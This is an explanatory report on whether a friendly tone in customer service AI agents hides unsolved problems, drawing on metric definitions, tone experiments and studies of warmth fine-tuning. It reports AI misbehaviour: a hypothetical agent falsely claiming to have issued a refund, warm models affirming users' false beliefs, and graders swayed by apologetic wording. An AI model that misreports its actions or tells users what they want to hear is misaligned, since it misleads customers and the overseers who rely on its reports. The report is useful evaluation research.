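# Friendly Tone and Unresolved Problems in Customer Service AI

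## How customer service AI works and how its success is counted

A customer service AI agent is a program that talks with a company's customers, by text or voice, and tries to resolve issues such as a late parcel, a wrong charge or a flight they need to change. Current agents run on a large language model (LLM), software that has learned patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer messages written in ordinary language. Companies connect the model to their own records so that it can change a customer's account as well as discuss it. They often judge the results by customer ratings, the emotional tone of what customers write, and the share of chats that never reach an employee. None of these figures directly measures whether the customer's problem was solved. A company can make the agent's messages warmer, meaning more friendly, caring or empathetic, without changing what the agent gets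 done. This raises the question of whether a warm style can keep the figures high while customers' problems go unsolved.

### What an agent does with a request

In an invented example, a customer buys one pair of headphones and finds two $60 charges on her card. She opens a chat and writes that the shop has charged her twice.

The agent first has to work out what the customer wants. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a guide from Microsoft, which sells contact-center software, divides an agent's work into understanding, reasoning and responding. Understanding includes distinguishing a complaint that needs a fix from a question that needs an answer. The agent then looks up the order by sending a command (a "tool call") to the shop's payment system and finds two payments for it. Next it checks the shop's policy, which might allow refunds of duplicate charges up to $200 without approval. If the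 policy allows the refund, the agent sends a second command to enter a $60 refund in the payment system, then tells the customer. If the agent isn't authorized to handle the case, or the customer asks for a person, it hands the chat to an employee, which is called escalation.

The same parts appear in the tests that researchers build for these systems. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes recent tests as combining dialogue, tool calls and domain policies. An influential example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), uses simulated shoppers and airline passengers. These simulated customers cannot see what passes between the agent and the company's systems, and real customers mostly can't either. The customer with the double charge sees a sentence about a refund, but the refund itself happens separately, in a system she cannot see.

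Company software blocks some mistakes. In τ-bench, for example, the software returns an error if the model tries to use a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free, exist only in a written policy that the model has to follow. Following the policy sometimes means refusing a request, as in one τ-bench case where a passenger asks to change a basic economy ticket and the model should refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

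Agents vary in how much freedom they have. Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution* distinguishes a suggestion that an employee must act on from a resolution in which the software acts itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle arrangement used in 2024 at Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. The agent handled only standardized problems, a human worker supervised each of its chats, and monitoring software flagged chats that seemed to be going wrong.

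Older chatbots are usually rule-based or scripted. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, explains that such chatbots follow a decision tree or match keywords to select a reply that somebody wrote in advance. A menu might include "check my balance" and "make a payment" but no option for double charges. The bot can still be friendly, since its author can write friendly lines. When it is wrong, it usually gives the same wrong answer to everyone who takes the same path, whereas an LLM can compose a new false statement for one customer, such as that it has just issued a refund.

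Several of the best-known failures involve older kinds of bots, or bots whose workings nobody established. Air Canada's chatbot, which gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund, is often cited as an AI case. The airline said it had developed the bot before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine, a Canadian legal magazine, and the tribunal that ruled on the dispute heard no evidence about the technology. The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, answered from predetermined scripts, as CFJC Today (2025), a Canadian news site, reported while the agency was piloting a generative replacement. Tests of the scripted Charlie are therefore weak evidence of how the replacement performs. The agency told Parliament's Standing Committee on Public Accounts in October 2025 that the generative bot would soon draw on more than 18,000 webpages, up from 6,000.

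### Who produces each number

The customer satisfaction score (CSAT) is based on customers' ratings of a contact after it ends, usually from 1 to 5. *How to Measure Contact Center Performance* (2019), a guide from the US General Services Administration (GSA), recommends aiming for a 4 or 5 on 90% of contacts. Companies report the score either as an average or as the share of favorable ratings, and the choice can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose five customers give one agent 5, 5, 3, 3 and 3, and five others give a second agent 4, 4, 4, 4 and 1. The first agent has the better average, 3.8 against 3.4, but the second has twice the share of favorable ratings (4 or 5), 80% against 40%. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents*, the manual for its agent-building product, uses both forms. Neither figure includes customers who ignore the survey.

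Sentiment is the emotional tone of the customer's words, as scored by software. Google Cloud's version scores only the customer's messages, each between −1 and 1, and labels the whole conversation positive at 0.5 or above, negative at −0.5 or below, and neutral in between. The software can score customers who never answer a survey, but it measures only how they sound. A customer who writes "thank you so much" has expressed gratitude whether or not they received any money.

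Containment is the share of contacts that end without reaching a human employee, and it can be calculated directly from the chat log. Lazzaro (2026) explains in *Why customer service leaders are sounding the alarm on containment rate* that the measure assumes a customer who never needed a person must have got help from the machine. But a customer who gives up in disgust also counts as contained. Lazzaro was writing for Ada, a vendor promoting a competing measure, but this objection follows from the definition of containment.

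A repeat contact occurs when a customer comes back about the same problem within a set period. Companies count these from their contact records. Wang and colleagues call a repeat contact a "retrial" and use a period of seven days. Desmarais, in *First Call Resolution Reimagined*, gives a range of 1 to 30 days for call centers. Desmarais also notes that the system may not recognize a customer who calls from another phone, and that a customer who gives up without a solution looks the same in the records as one whose problem is solved.

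First-contact resolution is the share of problems solved in one contact. Either the customer or the company may judge whether a problem was solved, so two companies that both report 75% may have measured quite different things. Desmarais, whose firm sells customer surveys, lists eight ways to produce the figure. In five, the customer decides, through one of four kinds of survey or by answering a direct question from the employee. In the other three, the company decides, by tracking repeat calls, having a quality reviewer listen, or letting the employee mark the case closed.

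Resolution itself means that the company has solved the problem, or has correctly and clearly refused the request, as checked against the facts of the case. The measure closest to it is verified task success, which compares the final state of a database, or the agent's actions, with a known correct outcome and takes nobody's opinion into account. Yao and colleagues compute it as

r = r_action × r_output,

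where each term is 0 or 1. The action term is 1 only if the final database matches the single correct outcome exactly. The output term is 1 only if the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed. In one of their tasks a shopper wants to return a water bottle, and the agent passes only if it returns that item to the right card and states two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Because the terms multiply, a correct return with a missing amount scores 0, and so does a lovely explanation with no return.

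An agent can score 1 and still have violated the policy. For example, it might have processed the return without asking the customer to confirm, which the database comparison does not catch. The method also requires someone to write down the right outcome beforehand. Test designers can do that, but a company with live customers generally has to work out afterward, from its payment and order records, what should have happened.

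### The double charge, scored by each measure

Suppose the agent apologizes to the customer, sympathizes with her over the nasty surprise, and says it has already refunded the extra $60, which will reach her card in five to seven business days. But the refund command failed, or the agent never sent one. The customer thanks the agent, closes the chat and rates the agent a 5.

| Measure | Source of the number | Result for this chat |
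|---|---|---|
| CSAT | The customer, just after the chat | 5 out of 5 |
| Sentiment | Software reading her messages | Negative at the start, positive at the end; probably neutral or positive overall |
| Containment | The chat log | Contained |
| Repeat contact | Contact records over seven days | None |
| First-contact resolution | The customer, an employee or contact records, depending on the company | Resolved, if she answers on the day or the company waits only seven days |
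| Verified task success | Payment records against the correct outcome | 0 |

The agent's promise helped produce the repeat-contact result. Seven business days from a Monday end on Wednesday of the following week, nine days later. The customer has no reason to complain until then, and by that time the seven-day window has closed. A 30-day window would include her complaint if she came back on day ten, but the measure would miss the problem with any window if she never checked her statement. If she does come back angry, her low rating applies to the second chat, and possibly to the employee who fixes the problem.

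Something close to this happens in practice. The CFPB quotes a bank customer whom a chat agent told that a dispute would be open and a conditional credit would follow within 48 hours. Neither appeared. A second chat agent confirmed that no dispute existed and made the same promise, and the customer was talking to a third when writing the complaint. It is unclear from the complaint whether the agents were people or software, or whether any of them was especially friendly.

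Microsoft's example of good service also involves a duplicate charge. It contrasts a sympathetic reply with a brisk one: "There's a duplicate charge from October 15th. I'm removing it now." The brisk reply is better if the charge is actually removed. If it isn't, the customer has received a shorter false promise, and she might well rate that a 5 too. A high rating after a failed refund therefore doesn't prove that a warm tone raised the score. To show that, we would need to know how she would have rated the same false promise in a plain style.

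### Satisfied and resolved are separate questions

Each contact has an answer to both questions, which gives four combinations.

| | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| **Satisfied** | The refund arrives and the customer is pleased. | The agent is kind, the customer gives it a 5, and the refund never arrives. |
| **Dissatisfied** | The refund arrives after a maddening chat, or the agent correctly and clearly refuses a refund that the policy rules out. | The refund never arrives, and the customer is angry about it. |

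This report is mainly concerned with the top right cell, where the customer is satisfied but the problem is unresolved. The bottom left cell is easy to overlook, but it includes customers who were correctly refused and are unhappy about it. Suppose the customer did order two pairs of headphones, which explains the two $60 charges, and the return period is over. An agent that explains this plainly has done its job, but it may still get a rating of 1. A company that tunes its agent on ratings alone will push it toward granting refunds it should refuse, or toward vague answers that leave the customer hopeful. A vague refusal counts as unresolved even if the company was right to refuse, because the customer still doesn't know whether she will get a refund. A clear refusal that the policy does not support also counts as unresolved, even if she accepts it.

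Company averages are not enough to fill in the table. If customers are satisfied in 80% of contacts and 80% of contacts are resolved, the satisfied but unresolved share could be anywhere from zero, if the same contacts are in both groups, to 20%, if every customer with an unresolved problem is satisfied. To find the actual share, a company needs the rating and the outcome for the same contact. Many contacts have no rating, and some end in a silent exit, in which the customer leaves without indicating whether the problem was solved.

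### Four ways a friendly tone could hide an unsolved problem

Warmth could raise the figures in four ways. Each needs its own evidence, because any one could occur without the others.

A warm tone may raise a customer's rating directly, even if she isn't mistaken about anything. She may know that her refund is still uncertain but like the agent anyway, and give it a 4 when she would have given a plainer agent a 3. To show this effect, researchers would have to keep the outcome fixed, change only the tone and compare the ratings.

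A warm tone may also leave the customer believing that the matter is settled, so that her rating is based on a mistaken belief. In the double-charge case, the false statement about the refund largely creates that belief by itself, so warmth would contribute only if it made the statement more convincing or made her less likely to check. Ratings can't distinguish this effect from customers simply liking the tone. To tell the two apart, someone has to ask customers what they think has happened to their money and compare the answers with the records.

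A customer may also doubt that anything will happen but leave politely, because it feels rude to press an agent that has been so nice or to demand a person instead. Her departure raises containment, and some vendors also count it as a resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* explains that Intercom's agent, Fin, records a conversation as "assumed resolved" when the customer leaves without asking for an employee or giving negative feedback. The conversation can therefore count as a success without any rating from the customer. To find evidence that friendliness has this effect, researchers would have to follow customers after warm and plain chats and see whose problems were still open.

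Finally, warmth may sway the software that grades the chat. Many companies now use an LLM judge, a language model that reads transcripts and answers set questions about them, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes a way to test for this. The researchers make a transcript more sympathetic, changing "I understand" to "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that", leave the problem-solving alone, and check whether the judge's yes or no changes. If it does, apologies can raise the company's quality scores even when no customer is fooled. Like the customer, a judge that reads only the transcript can't see the payment system, so it can mark the $60 as refunded because the agent said so.

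## Experiments that change the agent's tone and measure customer ratings

If a warm tone raises ratings by itself, customers who get the same result should score a warm agent higher than a plain one. Researchers have tested this with airline staff, food deliveries, chatbots and voice assistants, and found that the effect depends heavily on the customer and the timing. Warmth is most likely to help early in an interaction, with customers who enjoy a sociable exchange, and when it comes from a person. It tends to lower ratings when the agent offers it instead of working on an urgent problem, or when an apology alerts customers to a failure they hadn't noticed. Most of the experiments used employees or scripted bots, so they are better evidence of how people react to tone than of how today's AI agents would score.

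### Cheerful employees and cheerful bots

Companies generally advise service staff to sound pleased to help, and customers tend to rate cheerful staff higher. In *Bots with Feelings* (2022), Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested whether the same is true of chatbots. Their cheerful chatbots used more exclamation points and included words such as "delighted", "happy" and "glad", according to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service*.

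In the first of three laboratory experiments, 155 people sought help with an item missing from a retail order. Each person dealt with either a human agent or a bot, and the agent was either cheerful or neutral. Cheerfulness raised ratings of the human agents but not of the bots. However, each of the four groups had only about 39 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

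They attribute the difference to two opposing reactions. One is emotional contagion, in which people who read a cheerful message become a little more cheerful, mostly without noticing, and judge the service more kindly. In Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service*, an interview from McGill University's business school, Han says this happened with the bots too. The other reaction is a violated expectation. Customers assume a machine can't feel anything, so a bot that claims to be delighted seems wrong to them, and they rate the service lower. They expect employees to have feelings, so a cheerful employee gets the benefit of contagion without much of this penalty. Han says the two reactions cancelled each other out for the bots.

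An average effect of zero can therefore hide gains with some customers and losses with others. In the second experiment, 88 people imagined returning a textbook and chatted with a cheerful or a neutral bot, then rated how far they saw such contacts as social relationships or as transactions. The sociable participants tended to appreciate the cheerful bot, while those who just wanted the transaction done had a worse experience with it. Because the ratings came after the chat, an irritating bot may have made some people feel more businesslike than usual. The third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, supported the explanation that customers react against emotion they don't expect from a machine. Zhang worries that a company doesn't know which kind of customer it has when the chat begins.

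None of the three experiments compared solved problems with unsolved ones, so they can't show whether cheerfulness makes up for an unsolved problem. They also date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that writes fluently about feelings. The penalty for cheerful bots depends on customers believing that machines have no feelings. If that belief has weakened, customers may rate cheerful bots higher now than they did then.

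### Sympathy and solutions at the airport desk

Sympathy also takes time in a conversation about an urgent problem. *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness* (Marinova, Singh and Singh, 2018) scored airline employees separately on "solving work", meaning words that show competence or action, such as "because", "transfer" and "investigate", and on "relational work", meaning words that show courtesy or compassion, such as "sorry" and "appreciate". Each score depends on which of these words the employee used, how strong they were and how long they took to say.

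Solving work in this sense describes how an employee talks, not whether the problem is resolved. An employee who offers to transfer a passenger to another flight but never does it scores as high as one who makes the transfer.

The recordings came from *Airline*, a television series that followed easyJet in Britain and Southwest in the United States between 1998 and 2006. The researchers cut 102 conversations about passengers' problems into segments of 20 to 60 seconds. They had assistants watch the video without sound and judge each passenger's satisfaction from face, posture and gestures. The table shows the estimated rise in satisfaction for each unit of solving work at different levels of relational work.

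| Relational work | Start of conversation | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.28 | 0.91 | 1.54 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| High | −0.07 | −0.16 | −0.25 |

None of the figures in the bottom row differs reliably from zero, and neither does the average figure at the start. Talk about solutions therefore helped more as the conversation went on, but only for employees whose sympathy stayed at about the average level or below. Smiles and other cheerful body language had much the same effect as sympathetic words.

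Marinova and her coauthors explain the timing by what passengers want at each stage. At first, passengers regard "I am sorry" as normal, and it may calm them enough to explain what has happened. Once they are waiting to hear their options, more sympathy seems like a delay. Another explanation is that employees may have expressed more sympathy when they had nothing else to offer. The footage is also limited because the series editors trimmed between 30 minutes and more than three hours of shooting to ten minutes or less.

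One experiment addressed both difficulties. The researchers recruited 568 people who had flown in the previous two years and played each of them a recorded conversation about lost baggage or a missed flight, with automated voices reading both parts. They varied whether the employee did a lot or a little of two things, solving work and relational work, and kept the customer's words, the length of the employee's replies and the final outcome the same. Participants then rated their satisfaction from the customer's point of view.

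When the employee did little to solve the problem, extra sympathy made no reliable difference to satisfaction. When the employee did a lot, extra sympathy lowered satisfaction by 0.39 points for lost baggage and 0.43 for missed flights, on a score that combined three questions. Problem-solving had larger effects. When the employee showed little sympathy, more problem-solving raised satisfaction by 0.78 points for lost baggage and 0.94 for missed flights. When the employee showed a lot, the gain shrank to 0.44 for missed flights and was too small to distinguish from zero for lost baggage.

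This is close to an ideal test of whether warmth raises ratings directly, and for these travelers it did not. But the employee's replies were always the same length, so sympathetic words left less room for other words. A chat agent can add a line of sympathy without removing a useful one. Singh similarly says in Smart Customer Service's *Customers Don’t Want Apologies, They Want Solutions* that "Empathizing by itself is not the problem" and that it does harm only when it comes at the expense of solving.

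Airport desks are also an unusually hurried setting. Grewal, Ludwig and colleagues, in *How Frontline Employees’ Relational Communication in Online Service Interactions Drives Customer Satisfaction*, reach a more favorable conclusion about employees in online chats. Customers typing at home may have more patience for small talk than travelers hurrying to catch a flight.

Listeners were more satisfied with the employee who talked more about solutions, even though the customer ended up with the same thing. They may reasonably have valued the effort or a wider choice of options. Still, the result is a concern for anyone who relies on ratings, because competent-sounding talk can raise them without a better outcome. In this experiment, it raised them far more than sympathy did.

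### Apologies, credits and late food

*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (Mahmood and Huang, 2023) compared an apology with an offer of money after a voice assistant had corrected its mistake. The analysis covered 40 people, who each ordered goods through a smart speaker in six shopping tasks. An experimenter behind a partition secretly chose the speaker's replies. In every task, the speaker confused one item with another that sounds the same, such as "flour" and "flower", and found the right one on the second attempt. It then either apologized or offered a $10 credit toward future purchases.

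People were more satisfied with how the speaker handled the error when it offered the credit (an average score of 4.47) than when it apologized (4.22). They found it warmer when it apologized (3.98 against 3.80), but both differences are small. The experiment had no condition in which the speaker corrected itself and moved on, so it can't show whether an apology is better than no apology.

The shop in this experiment was a mock-up and its goods were pictures printed on paper, so presumably nobody could spend the credit. The promise of money was enough to raise the scores.

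In the losing apology, the speaker also explained that it sometimes had difficulty distinguishing items with the same keyword. Combining an apology with an explanation does well when compared only with other verbal responses. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (Hill, Owen and Hough, 2026) summarizes a 2026 study of how robots recover from errors. Emotional responses such as apologies improved trust and eased frustration, while explanations improved people's understanding and their confidence about the next task. An explanation without an emotional response could seem cold or dismissive, and the two together worked best. So there is a case for some warmth after a mistake, provided the customer also learns what went wrong.

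An apology can lower ratings if the customer hasn't noticed a problem. *When Apologizing to Customers Hurts More Than It Helps* (Jenkins, Steffel and Fombelle, 2026) draws on a field experiment with a food delivery company, which involved 3,083 customers according to an early presentation by Jenkins (2019). Their meals arrived up to 15 minutes late (American Marketing Association, *Is a Company Apology Always Necessary?*). The company apologized to some of them before they could complain and sent the others no message. In a survey immediately afterward, customers who had received the apology were less satisfied, less trusting and less likely to recommend the service. Apologies also reduced repeat business, according to CMM's *Are Apologies for a Service Failure Always the Best Policy?* (2026).

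According to the researchers, this happened because many customers hadn't thought of a slightly late dinner as a failure until the company called it one. They also tested a plain notice that the delivery time had changed. Northeastern University reports that customers who received the notice were more satisfied than those who received an apology, even though both groups knew about the delay. Admitting fault therefore seems to account for some of the drop in satisfaction. Apologies did raise satisfaction when customers already knew something had gone wrong, for example because the company had cancelled the order or they had complained.

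Customers who open a chat about a problem usually belong to that last group, so this research isn't evidence against apologizing for a double charge. The research matters more when the agent discovers an error the customer hasn't mentioned, such as a second wrong charge from the month before. An agent that admits the error may get a lower rating than one that doesn't mention it. A company that tunes its agent on ratings would then be rewarding silence, and some customers would be satisfied only because they didn't know about the error.

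The American Marketing Association's *Apologizing Doesn't Always Make Things Better* describes research in which thanking customers for their patience restored satisfaction better than apologizing did. Thanks raise customers' self-esteem by directing attention to their generosity instead of the company's shortcomings. This is one of the clearer signs that wording can improve a rating after a failure, and the improvement comes from making the failure less prominent.

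### Humanlike bots and angry customers

Companies often try to make a bot friendlier by giving it a name and a face. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, in *Blame the Bot* (2022), tested how customers in different moods respond to this. Their humanlike bot was "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a cartoon portrait and wrote as "I". The plain version was "the Automated Customer Service Center". The researchers chose portraits that people had judged neither warm nor cold, so the experiments tested human likeness rather than warmth, though the two often go together.

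In one experiment, 197 people read a story in which they bought a camera for a trip, it arrived broken, and the replacement wouldn't come before they left. A version meant to make them angrier added shipping delays and a customer service line that passed them from one representative to another. Everyone then had a similar chat with one of the two bots, ending with a promise that a representative would be in touch. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a story meant to make people sad. The table shows the average ratings out of five stars.

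| Customer's mood | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.16 | 3.44 |
| Angry | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| Sad | 1.90 | 2.53 |

The difference for neutral customers could easily be due to chance. Angry customers gave ratings about half a star lower when the agent had human touches, while sad customers gave ratings more than half a star higher. If a company serves both, these effects can offset each other in the average, as they did with Han's sociable and businesslike customers.

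Another experiment traced the harm to inflated expectations. Before the chat, people expected more from Jamie than from the plain bot, 5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale. Afterward, they judged the two about equally effective. Customers in both moods were disappointed, but the angry ones were more inclined to punish the company, and their interest in buying from it fell from 3.57 to 2.73. In a final experiment, some people read beforehand that the bot might not succeed and that they shouldn't get their hopes up. They then expected no more from Jamie than from the plain bot, and the harm disappeared.

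The experiment that bears most directly on unsolved problems varied both how humanlike the bot was and whether it resolved the customer's request. The researchers analyzed responses from 365 people who had read an infuriating story about trying to buy a camera. For some, the bot answered the question about the camera and confirmed that it would arrive in time. The others got vague product information and a promise that someone would contact them. Among people who got the vague outcome, the average opinion of the company was 5.06 out of 7 with the plain bot and 4.28 with the humanlike one. When the bot gave a clear answer, the two versions did equally well. The test for whether the outcome changed the effect of the humanlike design fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the contrast is only suggestive.

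When the answer was vague, Jamie did worse than the plain bot with angry customers, the opposite of what we would expect if a personable bot could cover up an unsolved problem. But these customers had reason to know that the matter was still open, unlike a customer who has just been told that her refund is on its way. Even so, those who got the vague answer averaged 4.32 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, on whether they had received the help they needed. Apparently, a promise of further contact was enough for some of them to consider the problem dealt with. Such customers would also overstate resolution in a post-chat survey that asks whether their issue is resolved.

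Crolic and her coauthors also examined 461,689 chats from 2016 and 2017 between a European phone company's customers and its bot, which was presented as a young woman with a biography and a list of likes and dislikes. Among customers whose messages contained angry words, those who addressed the bot by name gave lower ratings. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because customers chose whether to use the name. A satisfaction score may also cover only a small share of chats. In this dataset, only 7.5% had a rating, and angrier customers were somewhat less likely to leave one.

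Humanlike features seem more useful when customers have no complaint. *Estimating the Impact of “Humanizing” Customer Service Chatbots* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2021) describes a field experiment with an American clothing retailer that buys back used clothes. Customers described their clothes to a chatbot, received a cash offer and, if they accepted it, printed a shipping label. The researchers gave the bot random combinations of humor, pauses before replying and social presence (signs that somebody is there). Customers completed more transactions with the more humanlike versions.

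Customers also became more sensitive to the size of the offer. The researchers think that people start to judge fairness, or to bargain, when a bot seems more like a person. Part of the benefit may have come from customers being more willing to give the personal details that a sale requires. The company can at least verify a completed sale in its records, but a sale isn't a satisfaction rating, and these customers hadn't brought the bot a problem to solve.

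### Evidence from language-model agents

Researchers can isolate the effect of tone in a scripted bot by changing "I will help" to "I'd be delighted to help" and nothing else. With an LLM, they usually change an instruction and let the model rewrite its own replies. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) used this method on Tern, a travel-planning service whose chat assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Between November 2024 and April 2025, the researchers randomly divided 282 users into three groups. The first group's assistant had instructions to be enthusiastic, act like a charming hotel concierge and use emojis where suitable. The second group's had instructions to be neutral and expressionless, and the third group's had no instruction about tone.

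| Tone instruction | Users | Bought a subscription | Clicked a partner link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 86 | 13 (15%) | 17 (20%) |
| Neutral | 105 | 15 (14%) | 21 (20%) |
| None | 91 | 5 (5%) | 18 (20%) |

The first group didn't buy more subscriptions than the second, as it should have if enthusiasm increased sales. The paper reports a p-value of 0.024 for this difference, but that must be a mistake, since the confidence interval for the same difference extends well to both sides of zero. The third group's lower figure is harder to explain. It could be chance, since the whole experiment had only 33 subscribers, or the tone instructions may have changed the replies in a way that had little to do with warmth.

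Users of the enthusiastic assistant did write longer messages than the other groups, by about 11 words, but they didn't send more of them. They may have written more because they were enjoying themselves or because they had to explain more.

People who chatted with the expressionless assistant used more positive-emotion words in their messages than people who chatted with the enthusiastic one. The researchers compared 28 features of the messages, so this difference may be due to chance. If it holds up, companies that track sentiment can't assume that a warmer agent will make customers sound warmer, and sentiment scores could even fall.

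Some research on friendly bots is more encouraging. Jirpongopas and her coauthors describe three online experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which a travel bot expressed concern for the user, such as worry that a crowded museum would spoil the visit. People trusted the bot more and were more satisfied. Concern of this kind also includes useful information, unlike "I'm delighted to help." Jirpongopas and her coauthors also cite experiments by Kull and colleagues in which a warm opening message made people engage more with a brand, especially if they already felt neutral or positive about it. That fits the airport recordings, where sympathy did the least harm at the start.

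A 2026 study by Cox and colleagues, as summarized by Hill and colleagues, compared chatbot tones and found that a polite bot was the most persuasive and provoked the least anger, while a direct one drew negative reactions. A company that removes gushing language from its agent's messages should probably keep them polite.

The Tern experiment didn't ask users for ratings, and nobody checked whether the three groups got equally good advice. The service used Google Maps to confirm that the places in its itineraries existed, but a real restaurant can still be closed on the day of the visit or two hours out of the way. The same model receives the tone instruction and recommends the restaurant, so the instruction could change the advice as well as the wording. Training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate.

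## Does making a model warmer make it less accurate?

A model that sounds warmer after retraining may also give more wrong answers, but researchers disagree about whether the warmth causes the errors. In one study, five models trained on warmer replies made more factual errors and agreed more often with mistaken users. A second team retrained smaller models on the same kind of conversations without changing the tone, and accuracy fell by about as much. The evidence against warmth is strongest when a user states a false belief, as customers often do about a company's rules.

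### Two ways to make a model warmer

A company can tell the model to be warm in an instruction called a system prompt, as in the Tern experiment. One prompt from the research instructs the model to write as if it were the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The prompt doesn't change the model itself, and the company can delete the prompt at any time.

The other way is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The company collects ordinary conversations, has a language model rewrite each reply in a warmer style with the same content, and trains its model to reproduce the rewritten replies. Each example slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make similar replies more likely. Those numbers also determine which facts the model gives, so training it to sound warmer can change the content of its replies.

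### Five models before and after warmth training

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Mistral Small, one of Alibaba's Qwen models and two sizes of Meta's Llama to sound warmer. They started with 3,667 replies from 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. GPT-4o rewrote the replies with instructions to keep the facts intact, and the researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

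Each model answered the same questions before and after the training: 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 medical questions and 125 prompts that tested whether the model would promote conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

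In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, researchers asked both models whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he had died in Berlin, but the warm one suggested exploring "this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea that he had escaped.

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. The average increase for plain questions was 7.43 points, so that range presumably describes the worse combinations of model, test and wording. The researchers varied the wording by adding a sentence to each question, such as a remark about the user's mood or a wrong guess at the answer.

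| What the user's message added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not reliably change the gap. The false-belief rows measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The original models were sycophantic too, but the warm ones were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief.

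Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' lower accuracy. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and arithmetic, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but controlling for length only reduced the accuracy gap from 7.43 points to 6.99.

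In the most important check, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were always lower than the warm models'. If retraining on these conversations were enough to cause the loss of accuracy, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

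A warm system prompt had similar but smaller and less consistent effects. Accuracy again fell most when the user had stated a false belief, by 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the bigger Llama.

### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that this comparison lacks a necessary control: a model retrained on the same conversations with their original replies. They rebuilt the data from the same public collection, expanded it to 15,870 conversations and made three versions. One kept ChatGPT's replies as they were, one made them all warm, and one adapted the tone to the topic. They retrained three small models on each version and ran 11 sets of tests covering mathematics, logic, programming, factual recall, truthfulness, honesty, sycophancy, safety, empathy, and medical knowledge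 and reasoning.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests that both teams used in some form.

| Test | Model | Before retraining | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Misconceptions | Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
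| | DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Medical questions | Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| | Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| | DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.3% after retraining on the original replies and to 59.8% on the warm ones. Retraining caused the drop, and warmth did not increase it on average, although it lowered Llama's and Qwen's trivia scores by another 4 points each. Some of the largest losses were in mathematics, where DeepSeek fell from 82% to 55% after retraining on the original replies.

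Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, meaning that the training material differs from the test tasks. The shared conversations are long and wandering, while most of the tests use single short questions. Training a model on these conversations may make it worse at answering such questions.

They then tried training on two versions of 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm only for emotional support. Both versions reduced accuracy much less than the shared conversations had. Llama lost 1 point in mathematics with the warm version, compared with 14 after training on the original ChatGPT replies. The smaller loss isn't surprising, since many of the new examples came from the same collections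 as the test questions.

Matching the tone to the task helped most on a test of honesty, which checks whether pressure makes a model contradict what it otherwise says. Uniform warmth lowered Llama's honesty score by 23 points, Qwen's by 9 and DeepSeek's by 13. With the matched tone, Llama's score fell by 8 points and DeepSeek's by 6, while Qwen's rose by 20. But all three models did worse on medical questions with the matched tone than with uniform warmth.

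### What the two designs leave open

The control with original replies is in principle the cleaner comparison, because it isolates what the warm rewriting adds. But Shi's team also trained their models much harder than the Oxford team did. They used about ten times as many conversations, in one pass instead of two, and twice the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the model. All of their models were small, and the only one that both teams retrained was the smaller Llama, which had lost general knowledge in the Oxford study. Training small models this heavily may have caused so much general damage that a modest effect of warmth couldn't be detected.

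The original replies also came from an older ChatGPT, while a language model had rewritten the warm ones. The rewriting may have corrected some mistakes, which would bias the comparison in favor of the warm version.

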